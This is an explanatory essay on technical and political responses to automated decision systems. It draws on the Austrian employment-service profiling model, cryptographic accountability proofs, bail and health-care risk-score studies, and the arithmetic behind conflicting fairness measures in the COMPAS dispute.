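# Political and Technical Responses to the Oversight of Automated Decision Systems

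## What are automated decision systems, and what makes a response technical or political?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about people, or that ranks, scores or flags them so that an official or manager can decide. Welfare agencies use these systems to choose whom to investigate, employers use them to sort applications, and banks use them to grant or refuse loans. Some systems apply rules that a programmer has written. Others use machine learning, where a computer fits the rule to records of past cases.

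People who agree that such a system has gone wrong often disagree about the remedy. Some think better measurement, testing and design can largely solve the problems. Others think that who uses the systems, who profits from them and who oversees them are political questions, and that answering them requires institutions. The Austrian employment service developed one such system and then had to delete it. It is a useful first example because researchers have since tested both its predictions and the policy behind it.

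### The Austrian employment model

In October 2018 the Austrian public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), announced that it would sort jobseekers by their statistical chance of finding work. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs the plan from official documents. People with a high chance would get less support because the AMS assumed they would find work anyway. People with a low chance would go to an outside provider because, in the service's experience, expensive programmes did little for them. Most of the money would go to the middle group. In an information sheet, the AMS added that outside help for the low group would give its advisers more time for the middle group and for placing people in jobs. *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025) describes this focus on the middle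 group as unique internationally. Employment services elsewhere mostly use such scores as an early warning of long-term unemployment.

The service was the operator, the agency or company that uses a system to decide about people. The research firm Synthesis Forschung was the vendor, the company that builds or sells the system. Like any such system, theirs consisted of data, a target, a model, thresholds and a resulting action.

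The data came from what jobseekers reported to the service and from social insurance records of their past employment. The service could also legally collect data on how employers recruit and hire, but it used none here. Developers train a model to predict a recorded quantity, called the target. The service picked two targets, at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months and at least 180 days within two years.

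The model turns a person's data into a score. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, the vendor's own documentation, published an illustrative equation for the seven-month target. It is a logistic regression: each characteristic carries a number, the numbers add up to a sum *s*, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Part of the sum looks like this:

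*s* = 0.10 − 0.14 (woman) − 0.15 (care duties) − 0.70 (aged 50 or over) − 0.67 (health impairment) + 0.28 (apprenticeship) + …

The constant of 0.10 represents a young Austrian man with no more than compulsory schooling, a service job, a steady work record and a favourable local labour market. His chance of finding work is 52%. For a woman who is otherwise identical, the sum falls to −0.04 and the chance to 49%. If she also has care duties, the sum is −0.19 and the chance 45%. A man with the same duties stays at 52%, because the vendor counted care duties only for women; the head of the service said the data showed almost no effect on men. An otherwise identical man over 50 has a 35% chance, so being over 50 lowered the chance far more than being a woman did, although the minus sign for women caused particular public concern. The equation is a simplification of the actual procedure, in which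 the vendor grouped past clients with the same characteristics and calculated the share of each group who had found work.

A threshold is the score above which a system flags, refuses or refers a case. Here, people with a chance above 66% on the seven-month target were placed in the high group, those with a chance below 25% on the two-year target in the low group, and everyone else in the middle group. The group determined the level of support, but a lower score did not always mean less help. A woman whose care duties lowered her seven-month score from 68% to 65% would have gained access to the full range of programmes, while one whose two-year score fell below 25% would have lost some of that access.

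### Complaints about accuracy and complaints about policy

The vendor reported that 80 to 84% of the people placed in the high group belonged there, as did 81 to 91% of those in the low group, but gave no figure for the middle group. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) got a much worse result when they rebuilt the version for young adults from the published coefficients and ran it on records of people under 25 who had registered as jobseekers in Vienna in 2014. The model misclassified about a third of them, and half of those it placed in the high group did not meet the seven-month target.

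Among people who did not find enough work, the share wrongly placed in the high group, and so given less support, was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men. Allhutter and colleagues had worried instead that the model would wrongly place disadvantaged people in the low group. The Vienna sample cannot rule that out, because it held only 678 people, fewer than a third of whom were used for the test, and the service did not assign anyone that young to the low group.

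Such complaints have technical remedies. When Achterhold and colleagues set separate thresholds for men and women, the gap shrank from 19 points to 4, but the share of correct placements in the high group fell from 50% to 38%.

The service defended the model by saying that it captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of inaccuracy. If women with care duties do find work less often, a model that counts care duties against them may well predict better than one that doesn't. In *Mind The Algorithm* (2019), Matthias Spielkamp, who runs an organisation that investigates automated decisions, raised an objection that would apply even if the model made no errors. He argued that a state which hands out support according to existing disadvantage reinforces that disadvantage, and that the people who chose to do so must answer for the choice.

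Evidence can also do much to settle whether the policy would have achieved its own aims. The model predicted a person's chance of finding a job, but not how much a course or a wage subsidy would raise that chance. To measure that gain, Eppel and colleagues used a close copy of the model to sort people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017, before any score had influenced who received which support. They then matched each programme participant with up to four similar non-participants and compared their employment over the next five years. Wage subsidies and job creation in the public and non-profit sectors helped the low group clearly more than the middle group. Training showed no consistent advantage for the middle group either, and only courses from external providers might have justified shifting some money to it.

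So the plan would, on the whole, have moved resources away from people who gained more from them. The estimates are not exact, because matching corrects only for differences in the records, and the copy used thresholds of 55% and 30% to reproduce the size of the original groups. But they undercut the service's main argument. They also complicate the charge that the policy harmed women as a class, since the middle group, which stood to gain, had the highest share of women. No such estimate can determine who deserves support. Even if the middle group had benefited most, one could still hold that the people with the worst prospects have the first claim on public help.

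Sources disagree on how much the low group stood to lose. According to Achterhold and colleagues, the service itself would have given these people no support measures. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade-press account of a later court ruling, reports that they had access to 90 to 95% of measures, but not to expensive specialised training.

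### What became of the model

Austria's data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020, months before the planned nationwide start. It objected that the service lacked a sufficient legal basis and was engaging in prohibited automated profiling. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the service appealed and won that December, a higher court sent the case back in 2023, and the Federal Administrative Court found for the service again on 1 September 2025. PPC Land reports that the court ruled this way because advisers interviewed every jobseeker and could overrule the score.

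In autumn 2020, before it won the case, the service deleted the data and everything it had developed, and so lost almost all of an investment of around 2.5 million euros, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, an Austrian news report. The service's head, Johannes Kopf, has ruled out a revival. Eurofound describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use, but the tool no longer exists.

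The legal fight was largely about whether advisers or software made the decision. The model's error rate and the merits of favouring the middle group did not decide what happened to it. The tests of the predictions and of the policy both appeared in January 2025, more than four years after the deletion.

### Stages of control and kinds of response

Spielkamp's organisation, AlgorithmWatch, warns that debates about accuracy and data quality tend to overlook the decision to use a system and how an operator develops, buys and deploys it. Someone can intervene when an operator decides to adopt a system or buys one, and during design, daily operation, appeals and withdrawal.

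Austria decided to adopt the system because of persistent long-term unemployment and a tight budget, and the responsible ministry came to hope it would save staff and money. Synthesis was commissioned to build it. Policy choices are easiest to miss in the design. The service chose the seven-month and two-year windows and did not explain why. Allhutter and colleagues point out that accounts of the thresholds differ. The vendor's 2018 document describes a formula that balances two kinds of correct prediction, whereas the service later told Austria's equal treatment ombud that it had set the thresholds so that errors would concentrate in the middle group, where people keep full support. This may well be the kinder arrangement, but the two percentages that set the thresholds are also a decision about who should bear the errors.

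Once the model was running, advisers had to treat the score as a "second opinion". Each office had an ombudsman for complaints, and advisers had to record any disagreement with a jobseeker about the assessment. The authority, an outside body, ordered the model's withdrawal. A remedy at one stage often cannot fix a fault at another. Even well-chosen separate thresholds for men and women, for example, would not have changed the preference for the middle group.

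A technical response changes the system or provides a way to measure it. Examples include bias corrections, explanation tools, cryptographic proofs and the separate thresholds. A political response, such as the 2020 ban, changes who may decide, on what authority and for whose benefit, and it works through law, public bodies, courts, bargaining or protest. Political responses often concern legitimacy, meaning whether those in control have the right to make a decision at all, rather than whether the decision is accurate or fair. Spielkamp describes a Finnish firm, later found never to have had any customers, that offered to build personality profiles of job applicants from their private emails. Even a flawless profile would not give an employer the right to read those emails, and for Spielkamp the legitimacy of the offer was never a question of technology.

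Many measures are both technical and political. When the law requires testing for bias, for example, a parliament decides who must test and what follows from a bad result. A statistician then has to choose and apply a fairness metric, and these metrics can conflict. The European Union's AI Act also combines technical and political elements. A German Bundestag paper lists risk management, data quality and logging, alongside human oversight, among the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For such measures, it is more useful to ask which part produces the effect than to argue over whether to call the measure technical or political.

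### Technological fixes, wicked problems and solutionism

Alvin Weinberg, an American physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the phrase "technological fix" in the mid-1960s. It meant using technology to solve a social problem with little or no change in how people behave. Weinberg recommended such fixes, though critics now use the phrase as an insult. He reasoned that social problems are hard to solve directly because this requires persuading many people to act differently, which is slow and often fails. A safer car, for example, reduces road deaths sooner than a campaign for careful driving. Weinberg thought a fix could relieve the harm and allow time for social reform, but he did not expect it to replace that reform.

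One can make a case of this kind for the Austrian model. Persuading employers to stop passing over mothers might take decades, advisers had little time for each client, and the service maintained that advisers judged jobseekers' chances more pessimistically than the software did. A tool that helps advisers judge faster and better doesn't require anyone to change their attitudes. The case is weaker for the budget, because the Austrian model divided scarce money. A safer car protects everyone in it, but here more for one group meant less for another, and engineering cannot resolve that conflict.

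In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, called the problems of social policy "wicked". Hatipoğlu's *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles* summarises these as problems with no final formulation, no clear stopping rule and no single test of success. Rittel and Webber wanted to explain why planners kept failing at tasks that looked like engineering. An engineer can check whether a bridge stands, but a planner serves groups who want different things, and describing the problem already favours one kind of answer. If unemployment is due to a lack of skills, the answer is training; if it is due to discrimination by employers, the answer is enforcement. Nearly all the variables in the Austrian model described the jobseeker, so its design already located the problem mainly in the jobseeker.

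In 2026, İbrahim Hatipoğlu, a researcher in public administration, restated the argument as it applies to automated government. A model needs a target, thresholds and proxies (measurable stand-ins for things that nobody can measure directly). In welfare, choosing these means ranking thrift against dignity and suspicion against trust, and no dataset can supply that ranking. Once the ranking is built into software, citizens face a score and may not notice that anyone made a political decision. Hatipoğlu's examples include Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued welfare debts based on averaged incomes, and a British system that flagged about 200,000 housing benefit claims for review. Two thirds of the claims it referred as high-risk turned out to be legitimate. A better model could lower that share, but a government would still have to decide how many honest claimants it may trouble to find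 one overpayment.

This seems right about targets and thresholds, but a problem that is wicked as a whole can still contain questions that have answers, such as whether wage subsidies help the low group.

"Solutionism" is the newest of these terms. Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology, used it in 2013 for the habit, common in Silicon Valley, of recasting complicated social situations as neat problems with computable solutions, or as processes that the right algorithm could easily optimise. He argued that solutionists reach for an answer before asking whether there is a problem, and that some of the inefficiency and ambiguity they want to remove is worth keeping. An adviser's interview looks inefficient when measured in cases per hour, but it gives a jobseeker the chance to bring up debts or a housing crisis, neither of which appeared in the Austrian model.

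### Who uses these systems, who profits and who oversees them

Spielkamp concludes that whether automation benefits or harms people is chiefly a political question, and that nobody needs a degree in mathematics or computer science to join the discussion. The discussion still needs experts. Economists using a statistical matching method produced the best evidence against the Austrian policy, but they were testing a goal that others had set. The dispute centres on three questions about the people who set such goals.

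Affected people, meaning those about whom a system decides, often do not know who uses it. Spielkamp complains that the public regularly cannot find out who operates a system, for what purpose, and on what political and statistical assumptions. Spielkamp grants that disclosure alone gives nobody a way to object, but regards it as a precondition for deciding whether a society wants the system.

One question to ask about an automated decision system is who profits from it. In Austria, the ministry expected savings and the vendor had a contract, while the promised gain for jobseekers now looks doubtful. Spielkamp's sharpest example is SABRE, a computer reservation system run by American Airlines. Once rival airlines used it too, the company rigged the display in favour of its own flights. Its president, Robert Crandall, told a congressional hearing that the company had built the system to gain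 this advantage. In 1984 the US government ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

Several Austrian bodies could oversee the model. The Court of Auditors, the Ombudsman Board, the equal treatment ombud, the data protection authority and the administrative courts all dealt with it at some point, but only the data protection authority stopped it. The Court of Auditors had earlier pressed the service to become more efficient, which the model was meant to achieve.

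## What can technical methods settle about a system?

A court or an auditor needs evidence of what a system did before judging it. The case for technical responses starts with software's ability to leave better evidence than an official can. An official who refuses a claim may forget the reasons or misreport them. Software applies a rule, and Brookings' *Why AI is just automation* points out that an operator can record the facts of a case, the rule and the result perfectly and review them later. Each of the methods below uses such evidence differently, and each starts from a choice somebody has already made.

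### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) explains why publishing a rule is often a poor way to show that it was the same for everyone. If a tax authority published the signs of evasion it looks for, evaders would learn to avoid them. A lender cannot publish its applicants' finances. With machine learning, the source code reveals the learning method but not the rule learned from the data. Even someone who understands the published rule cannot tell whether the agency used it in their case or an official picked them out on a whim.

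Their alternative lets an agency keep its rule secret and still prove that it applied the rule consistently. It relies on two cryptographic tools. The first, a commitment, works like a sealed envelope. A program takes any file and computes a short string, typically 128 or 256 bytes long, and a secret opening key. The string reveals nothing about the file, and nobody can feasibly find a different file and key that fit it. The second, a zero-knowledge proof, lets someone convince a checker that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. For example, a saleswoman could prove that she had paid enough tax on her sales without disclosing her prices.

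A tax authority choosing whom to audit could combine them as follows.

1. Well before any returns arrive, the authority writes its selection rule as software, computes a commitment A to it, and publishes A somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or the government's official journal.
2. For each taxpayer, it publishes a commitment B to the data in the return and a commitment C to the decision.
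3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the three belong together. If *f* is the rule, *x* the data and *y* the decision, the proof establishes that A contains *f*, B contains *x*, C contains *y*, and *f*(*x*) = *y*. All three stay hidden.
4. Anyone can check the proof and see that the same A appears in every case, which means that one rule produced all the decisions.
5. If a taxpayer sues, a court can order the authority to hand over the rule, the data and the opening keys. A rule that someone altered after publication will not match A.

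With commitments alone, an authority could publish a meaningless string or refuse to produce the key, and nobody would notice until the case reached court. The proof closes this gap because the authority cannot construct it unless A commits to a real rule.

Decisions that involve chance need one more safeguard. Kroll and colleagues use the example of the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which distributes 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect that the government rigs it, and winners may face reprisals at home from people who take a win as proof of secret work for the United States. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors and lax management produced incorrect results. Publishing the code would have settled little, because the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system. Nobody could repeat a draw and get the same result, and an operator could have rerun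 it until the names they wanted came up. Kroll and colleagues propose deriving every random choice from one recorded number, called a seed, which combines contributions from several sources, such as a public random-number service, a value the agency committed to in advance and a number the applicant writes on the form. Anyone with the seed can repeat the draw, and no single party controls the seed.

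It is harder to prove that the entries in the lottery match the people who applied. An operator could add invented entries and give any winning ones to favourites. Techniques from secure electronic voting can help, but more generally, a proof that the rule turned *x* into *y* does not show that *x* is true. For example, an agency that has recorded the wrong income for a claimant can still prove that it applied its rule to the income on record.

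The method also does not assess the rule itself. Kroll and colleagues state that applying a rule consistently does not make it good policy. The Austrian employment service could have proved that it scored every jobseeker with the same formula without changing its preference for the middle group.

Researchers have since applied these tools to government secrecy. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record-keeping system that lets the public check secret records against secret rules and prevents anyone from backdating an entry. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system for court-ordered surveillance in which judges, police and companies publish commitments to what they do, prove that their actions are consistent, and jointly compute overall statistics without revealing individual cases. The system ran efficiently in tests.

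Proofs are much harder to produce for machine learning, because proving that an operator trained a model as it claims means proving every step of a very long computation. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the most compact kind of proof is quick to check but takes far too much computing power to produce for a whole training run. Another kind takes less computing power, but its proofs grow with the size of the computation. The researchers combined the two to get a workable compromise.

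Technical evidence about a system, even a perfect proof, has no effect until someone acts on it. In *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*, which summarises discussions among 78 participants from research, government and industry, Albiston, Breaux and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical accountability, which supplies tamper-evident records of what a system did, from legal accountability, where political and legal processes use those records to hold someone responsible. They also warn that showing a system did something the law requires is much easier than showing it never does something the law forbids, such as rejecting every applicant from a protected group.

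### Why a model may be easier to question than a person

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, specialists in computing, economics and law, addresses that second task. Its central claim is that discrimination should be easier to prove when a model is involved than when a person decides alone.

Their argument begins with the unreliability of human testimony. A court can ask an employer why he turned down a woman, but he may lie, or he may not know. They cite experiments in which people were less likely to help a stranger when others were nearby. However the researchers asked about it afterwards, the subjects insisted that the other people had made no difference. An employer who sincerely denies bias may be mistaken in the same way.

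Building a model leaves a record of choices that an investigator can examine one at a time. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the program that scores applicants from the training program that produced it. Before the training program can run, somebody has to choose a target, a set of inputs, the past cases to learn from, and a learning procedure. Any gap between groups in the scores must come from these choices or from differences between the groups that existed before anyone built the model.

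The target, meaning the outcome a model is trained to predict, often deserves the most suspicion. A police force that selects recruits with a model trained to predict arrests will hire people who are good at making arrests and pass over those who are good at winning a neighbourhood's trust. A company that predicts whom its managers would have hired will reproduce the managers' prejudices. If a company says it chose punctuality as the target because it values punctuality, years of internal records may show whether it cared about punctuality before.

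Checking a model's inputs means asking what data the company chose to collect. An employer might gather rankings of four-year colleges and ignore two-year colleges, which Black students attend at relatively higher rates. The past cases used for training can also mislead. In a deliberately extreme example, a company hires only its weakest minority applicants for a while and then trains a model on their poor results. An outsider can check the training procedure by training another model on the same data. If that model predicts much better than the company's, the company may have trained its own badly on purpose.

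Finally, the investigator can rerun the finished model on an altered case. In the Austrian formula, changing only "woman" to "man" for a young jobseeker with care duties raises the chance of finding work by seven points, three from the entry for sex and four from the care duties. Interviewing an employment adviser could not separate the factors in a judgement this way.

Changing one fact and rerunning the model is less conclusive when that fact has affected others in the file. If an investigator changes a woman's recorded sex but leaves in a career break for childbirth, the result does not show how the model would have treated her had she been a man. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a model with no access to race may still rely on something correlated with it, such as neighbourhood. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) proposes first building a causal model,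 a diagram of which facts influence which others, and then changing everything that would have been different. But many diagrams usually fit the same data, so the choice between them depends on experiments, expert knowledge and stated assumptions. Two careful investigators could therefore test the same system and disagree about whether it discriminates.

Deleting race from a model's inputs doesn't reliably remove bias, and sometimes makes it worse. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendations for Black pupils than those pupils deserve. Only a model that has access to race can learn that Black students do better at college than their letters suggest, and correct for it. Discrimination law generally discourages this use of race, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest making the law more permissive where the human choices behind a model are properly controlled. They say models need "safeguards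 against the biases of the people who built them".

All of this depends on someone keeping the records and letting investigators use them. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require operators to store the training data and all other components, and they warn that without such rules discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Some systems, such as those that place online advertisements, are retrained so often that their operators may keep no copy of the version that made a given decision. The method also requires a legal definition of discrimination. An investigator may trace a pay gap to the fact that women do more child care, but cannot determine by rerunning the system whether an employer should have to make up for that.

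### The New York bail study

Kleinberg and colleagues also make a bolder claim, that better prediction by itself can greatly help disadvantaged groups. Their evidence comes from bail decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared a model with New York City judges, who decide after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under state law at the time, judges were supposed to base this decision on the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The model learned to predict this risk from the records of several hundred thousand arrests.

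The comparison is hard because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges may have jailed some of them for good reasons that appear in no file, such as how they behaved in the courtroom. The researchers relied on the fact that courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges were stricter than others. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, since their outcomes were known, and used the model to choose additional people to jail until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. Then they compared the failures among the remaining defendants with the stricter judge's record.

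In a simulation of the whole policy, ranking defendants by predicted risk produced better results than the judges' decisions. It would have allowed the city to jail up to 42% fewer people with no increase in crime, or to cut crime by up to 25% while jailing as many as before. "Crime" in these figures mainly means failing to appear in court, though the simulation also showed reductions in violent crime. Black and Hispanic people made up nine in ten jail inmates and would have gained most from the lower jailing rate. The 2017 working paper reports similar results in a national dataset. It also describes a model trained to imitate the judges, which suggested that a key problem was that they tended to treat irrelevant details as informative.

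The study is strong evidence that judges ranked defendants badly, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a courtroom, because the 42% figure depends on judges following the ranking. The study also assumes that pre-trial jail is meant to prevent the outcomes it measured. A city could use the same ranking to release more defendants or to keep its jails full of those ranked as riskiest. It could also decide that missing a court date is no reason to jail anybody.

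### Health spending as a stand-in for health need

A model can predict its target well and still do harm if the target is a poor proxy. The best-known demonstration comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier appointments. Places are scarce, so they use commercial risk scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

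Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used algorithms. They had the inputs, the scores, the target and the patients' later health records, which outsiders rarely get. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

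The tool did not use race as an input, and by one standard test it treated Black and White patients alike. It predicted medical spending in the following year, and patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia.

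The explanation is that Black patients received less care. They generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical obstacles, such as transport and child care, and to discrimination and distrust during medical visits. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when the doctor was also Black. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate Black patients' needs if its predictions are used to measure need.

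To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a fair selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure is for an ideal case in which the hospital already knows how ill everyone is. For a more practical test, they trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race. The models differed only in what they were trained to predict.

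| Target | Share of all spending accounted for by the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

Training the system to predict a different target nearly doubled the number of places going to Black patients, but made it somewhat less accurate at predicting spending. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. An index combining predicted health with predicted spending reduced that bias by 84%. Doctors had corrected much less of it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

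This is probably the best argument for technical responses. Researchers found a serious injustice by measurement, traced it to one design decision, and showed how to remove most of it without asking anyone to change their attitudes. Alvin Weinberg would have called it a good technological fix. But somebody had to ask whether spending was the right thing to predict. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the tool, because spending is easy to measure and the tool predicted it reliably. The researchers found the flaw only when they compared the scores with how ill patients were.

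Later work has tried to make such discoveries more routine. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a tool called AEquity on the same problem. With records from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, the tool could identify which of the three targets in the table produced the least bias. This is useful to hospitals that cannot afford a large study, but someone still has to propose the better target for comparison.

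*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* complicates the common advice to give a model as much information as possible. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend, for example, that an employer who records an applicant's school should also record the grades, so that good pupils from poor schools stand out. This works when the target measures the outcome of interest, but when the target is a proxy, an extra input can make the score worse. If police patrol some districts more heavily, a person's address helps predict arrest but reveals little about whether they commit crimes. Adding the address then improves the prediction of arrests but worsens the prediction of crime, and a developer who checks only how accurately the model predicts arrests will see only the improvement.

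Changing the target also does not change the programme's purpose. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients will benefit most from extra care, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that finding out who would benefit is a different and harder problem. The Austrian model had the same weakness. A better target also cannot show that 3% is the right number of places.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

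In the health study, each change of target changed who ranked highest. Developers can look for such differences deliberately, sometimes without changing the target. Many models can predict the same target about equally well but make mistakes on different people. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A developer can train many candidate models with different inputs, settings or samples of past cases, discard those that predict noticeably worse, and choose from the rest the one with the smallest gap between groups.

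The idea is in tension with Kleinberg and colleagues' claim that the scoring program is essentially determined once people have fixed the target, the inputs, the data and the training procedure. If several models are nearly tied, those choices determine the program less fully than they claim, and picking one of the tied models is a further decision that somebody should have to defend. Their proposal for outsiders to repeat the training would help here too, because an outsider who can build a more accurate model can also look for an equally accurate one that does less harm.

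The search for less discriminatory models matters in American law because of the doctrine of disparate impact. An employer's practice can be unlawful, even without intent to discriminate, if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the employer cannot justify it as a business necessity. Even a justified practice can be unlawful if the person suing shows that an alternative would serve the employer as well with less harm, and that the employer refuses to adopt it. A less discriminatory model of equal accuracy could be such an alternative, but the person suing must produce it and will rarely have the training data.

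In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so job applicants can still sue under the statute's employment provisions. But an operator now has less reason to expect a federal agency to ask whether it searched for a less discriminatory alternative.

Searching has legal risks, because the law also forbids treating individuals differently by race. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. Kroll and colleagues conclude that designers should address discriminatory effects before a system goes into use, when no identifiable person has yet won or lost a place. On that reasoning, a developer who compares candidate models during design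 is on safer legal ground than an operator who adjusts scores after seeing the results.

The search is most persuasive when it finds a model with a smaller gap and no loss of accuracy. Sometimes reducing the gap also reduces accuracy, as the separate thresholds did in the Austrian test. Somebody then has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and which gap to reduce, since measures of fairness can conflict. "Equal accuracy" also means equal accuracy in predicting the chosen target. The health-trained model in the table captured about a quarter less spending in its top group than the spending-trained one, so a developer who searched only for models that predicted spending equally well would have rejected it.

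## Can a measure of fairness decide what is fair?

Someone must choose which gap between groups to measure before a developer can look for the model with the smallest one. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures of fairness, and some of the most natural ones cannot be satisfied at the same time. The conflict comes from arithmetic, so it affects any software that makes mistakes.

### Two districts and one formula

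Suppose a benefits office uses software to flag claims for investigation in two districts, North and South, with 1,000 claimants each. In North, 400 claims contain an error, compared with 200 in South. In each district, 60% of the claims the software flags contain an error, and it misses 40% of all claims with errors.

In North the software catches 240 of the 400 faulty claims. These make up 60% of its flags, so it flags 400 people in all, 160 of them wrongly. This means that 26.7% of the 600 people in North with correct claims face a needless investigation. In South the software catches 120 faulty claims and flags 200 people, 80 of them wrongly, which is 10% of the 800 people with correct claims. An honest claimant in North is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in South, even though a flag is equally reliable in both.

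The share of people who did nothing wrong whom a system flags anyway is its false positive rate, or FPR. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, linked it to three other quantities:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of true cases in the group. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of true cases that the system misses.

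The formula follows from counting. A group of *N* people contains *pN* true cases, and the system catches (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which in the example means two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying the number of cases caught by this ratio gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who did nothing wrong gives the false positive rate. The rate is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 26.7% for North and 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 10% for South.

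If PPV and FNR are the same in both districts, the false positive rates must differ because *p*/(1 − *p*) does. To equalise those rates, an office must give up equal PPV or equal FNR. It could keep its flags equally reliable and miss more faulty claims in North. Bringing North's false positive rate down to 10% would allow only 60 wrong flags there, and so only 90 right ones, which means missing 310 of the 400 faulty claims. Or it could let flags be less reliable in South. Flagging another 133 honest people there would make the two rates match, but only 36% of South's flags would be right and nobody in North would be better off.

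Chouldechova thinks it may be best in some cases to let the reliability of flags differ between groups. An operator can do this less crudely than in the example by setting a separate threshold for each group.

Which inequality matters most depends partly on what happens to the people a system flags. Chouldechova considers a court that gives everyone with a high score the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference in average penalty between two groups is then the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the minimum were no prison and the maximum 12 months, the rates from North and South would mean that people from North who would not have reoffended served two months more on average than those from South. If a high score led to extra nursing or a training course instead, the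 same gap in false positive rates would favour North.

### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a tool made by the American company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The score draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The questions don't ask about race, but they do ask whether a parent ever went to jail. In 2016, *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the American newsroom ProPublica, concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

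The reporters had obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. The table uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which covers 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and treats a score of 5 or more as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
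| New arrest within two years (*p*) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Flags that were right (PPV) | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Reoffenders with a low score (FNR) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Non-reoffenders with a flag (FPR) | 44.9% | 23.5% |

ProPublica stressed the bottom two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely to have been missed. Northpointe analysed the data itself and rejected the conclusion of racial bias in *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant. Its defence relied on the second row, which shows that a flag was about as reliable for Black defendants as for white ones. In its reply, ProPublica quoted the view that the score might be unbiased "from the perspective of the sentencer" and still biased from the perspective of a defendant.

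Both sides had their figures right. The formula also gives an estimate of how much of the gap was unavoidable. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for Black defendants as for white ones, it would still have wrongly flagged 38% of the Black defendants who had no new arrest, against 23% of the white ones, a difference due entirely to the base rates. Most of the remaining gap arose because the tool missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. Chouldechova calculated that the tool would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders to bring the Black false positive rate down to the white one while keeping flags equally reliable.

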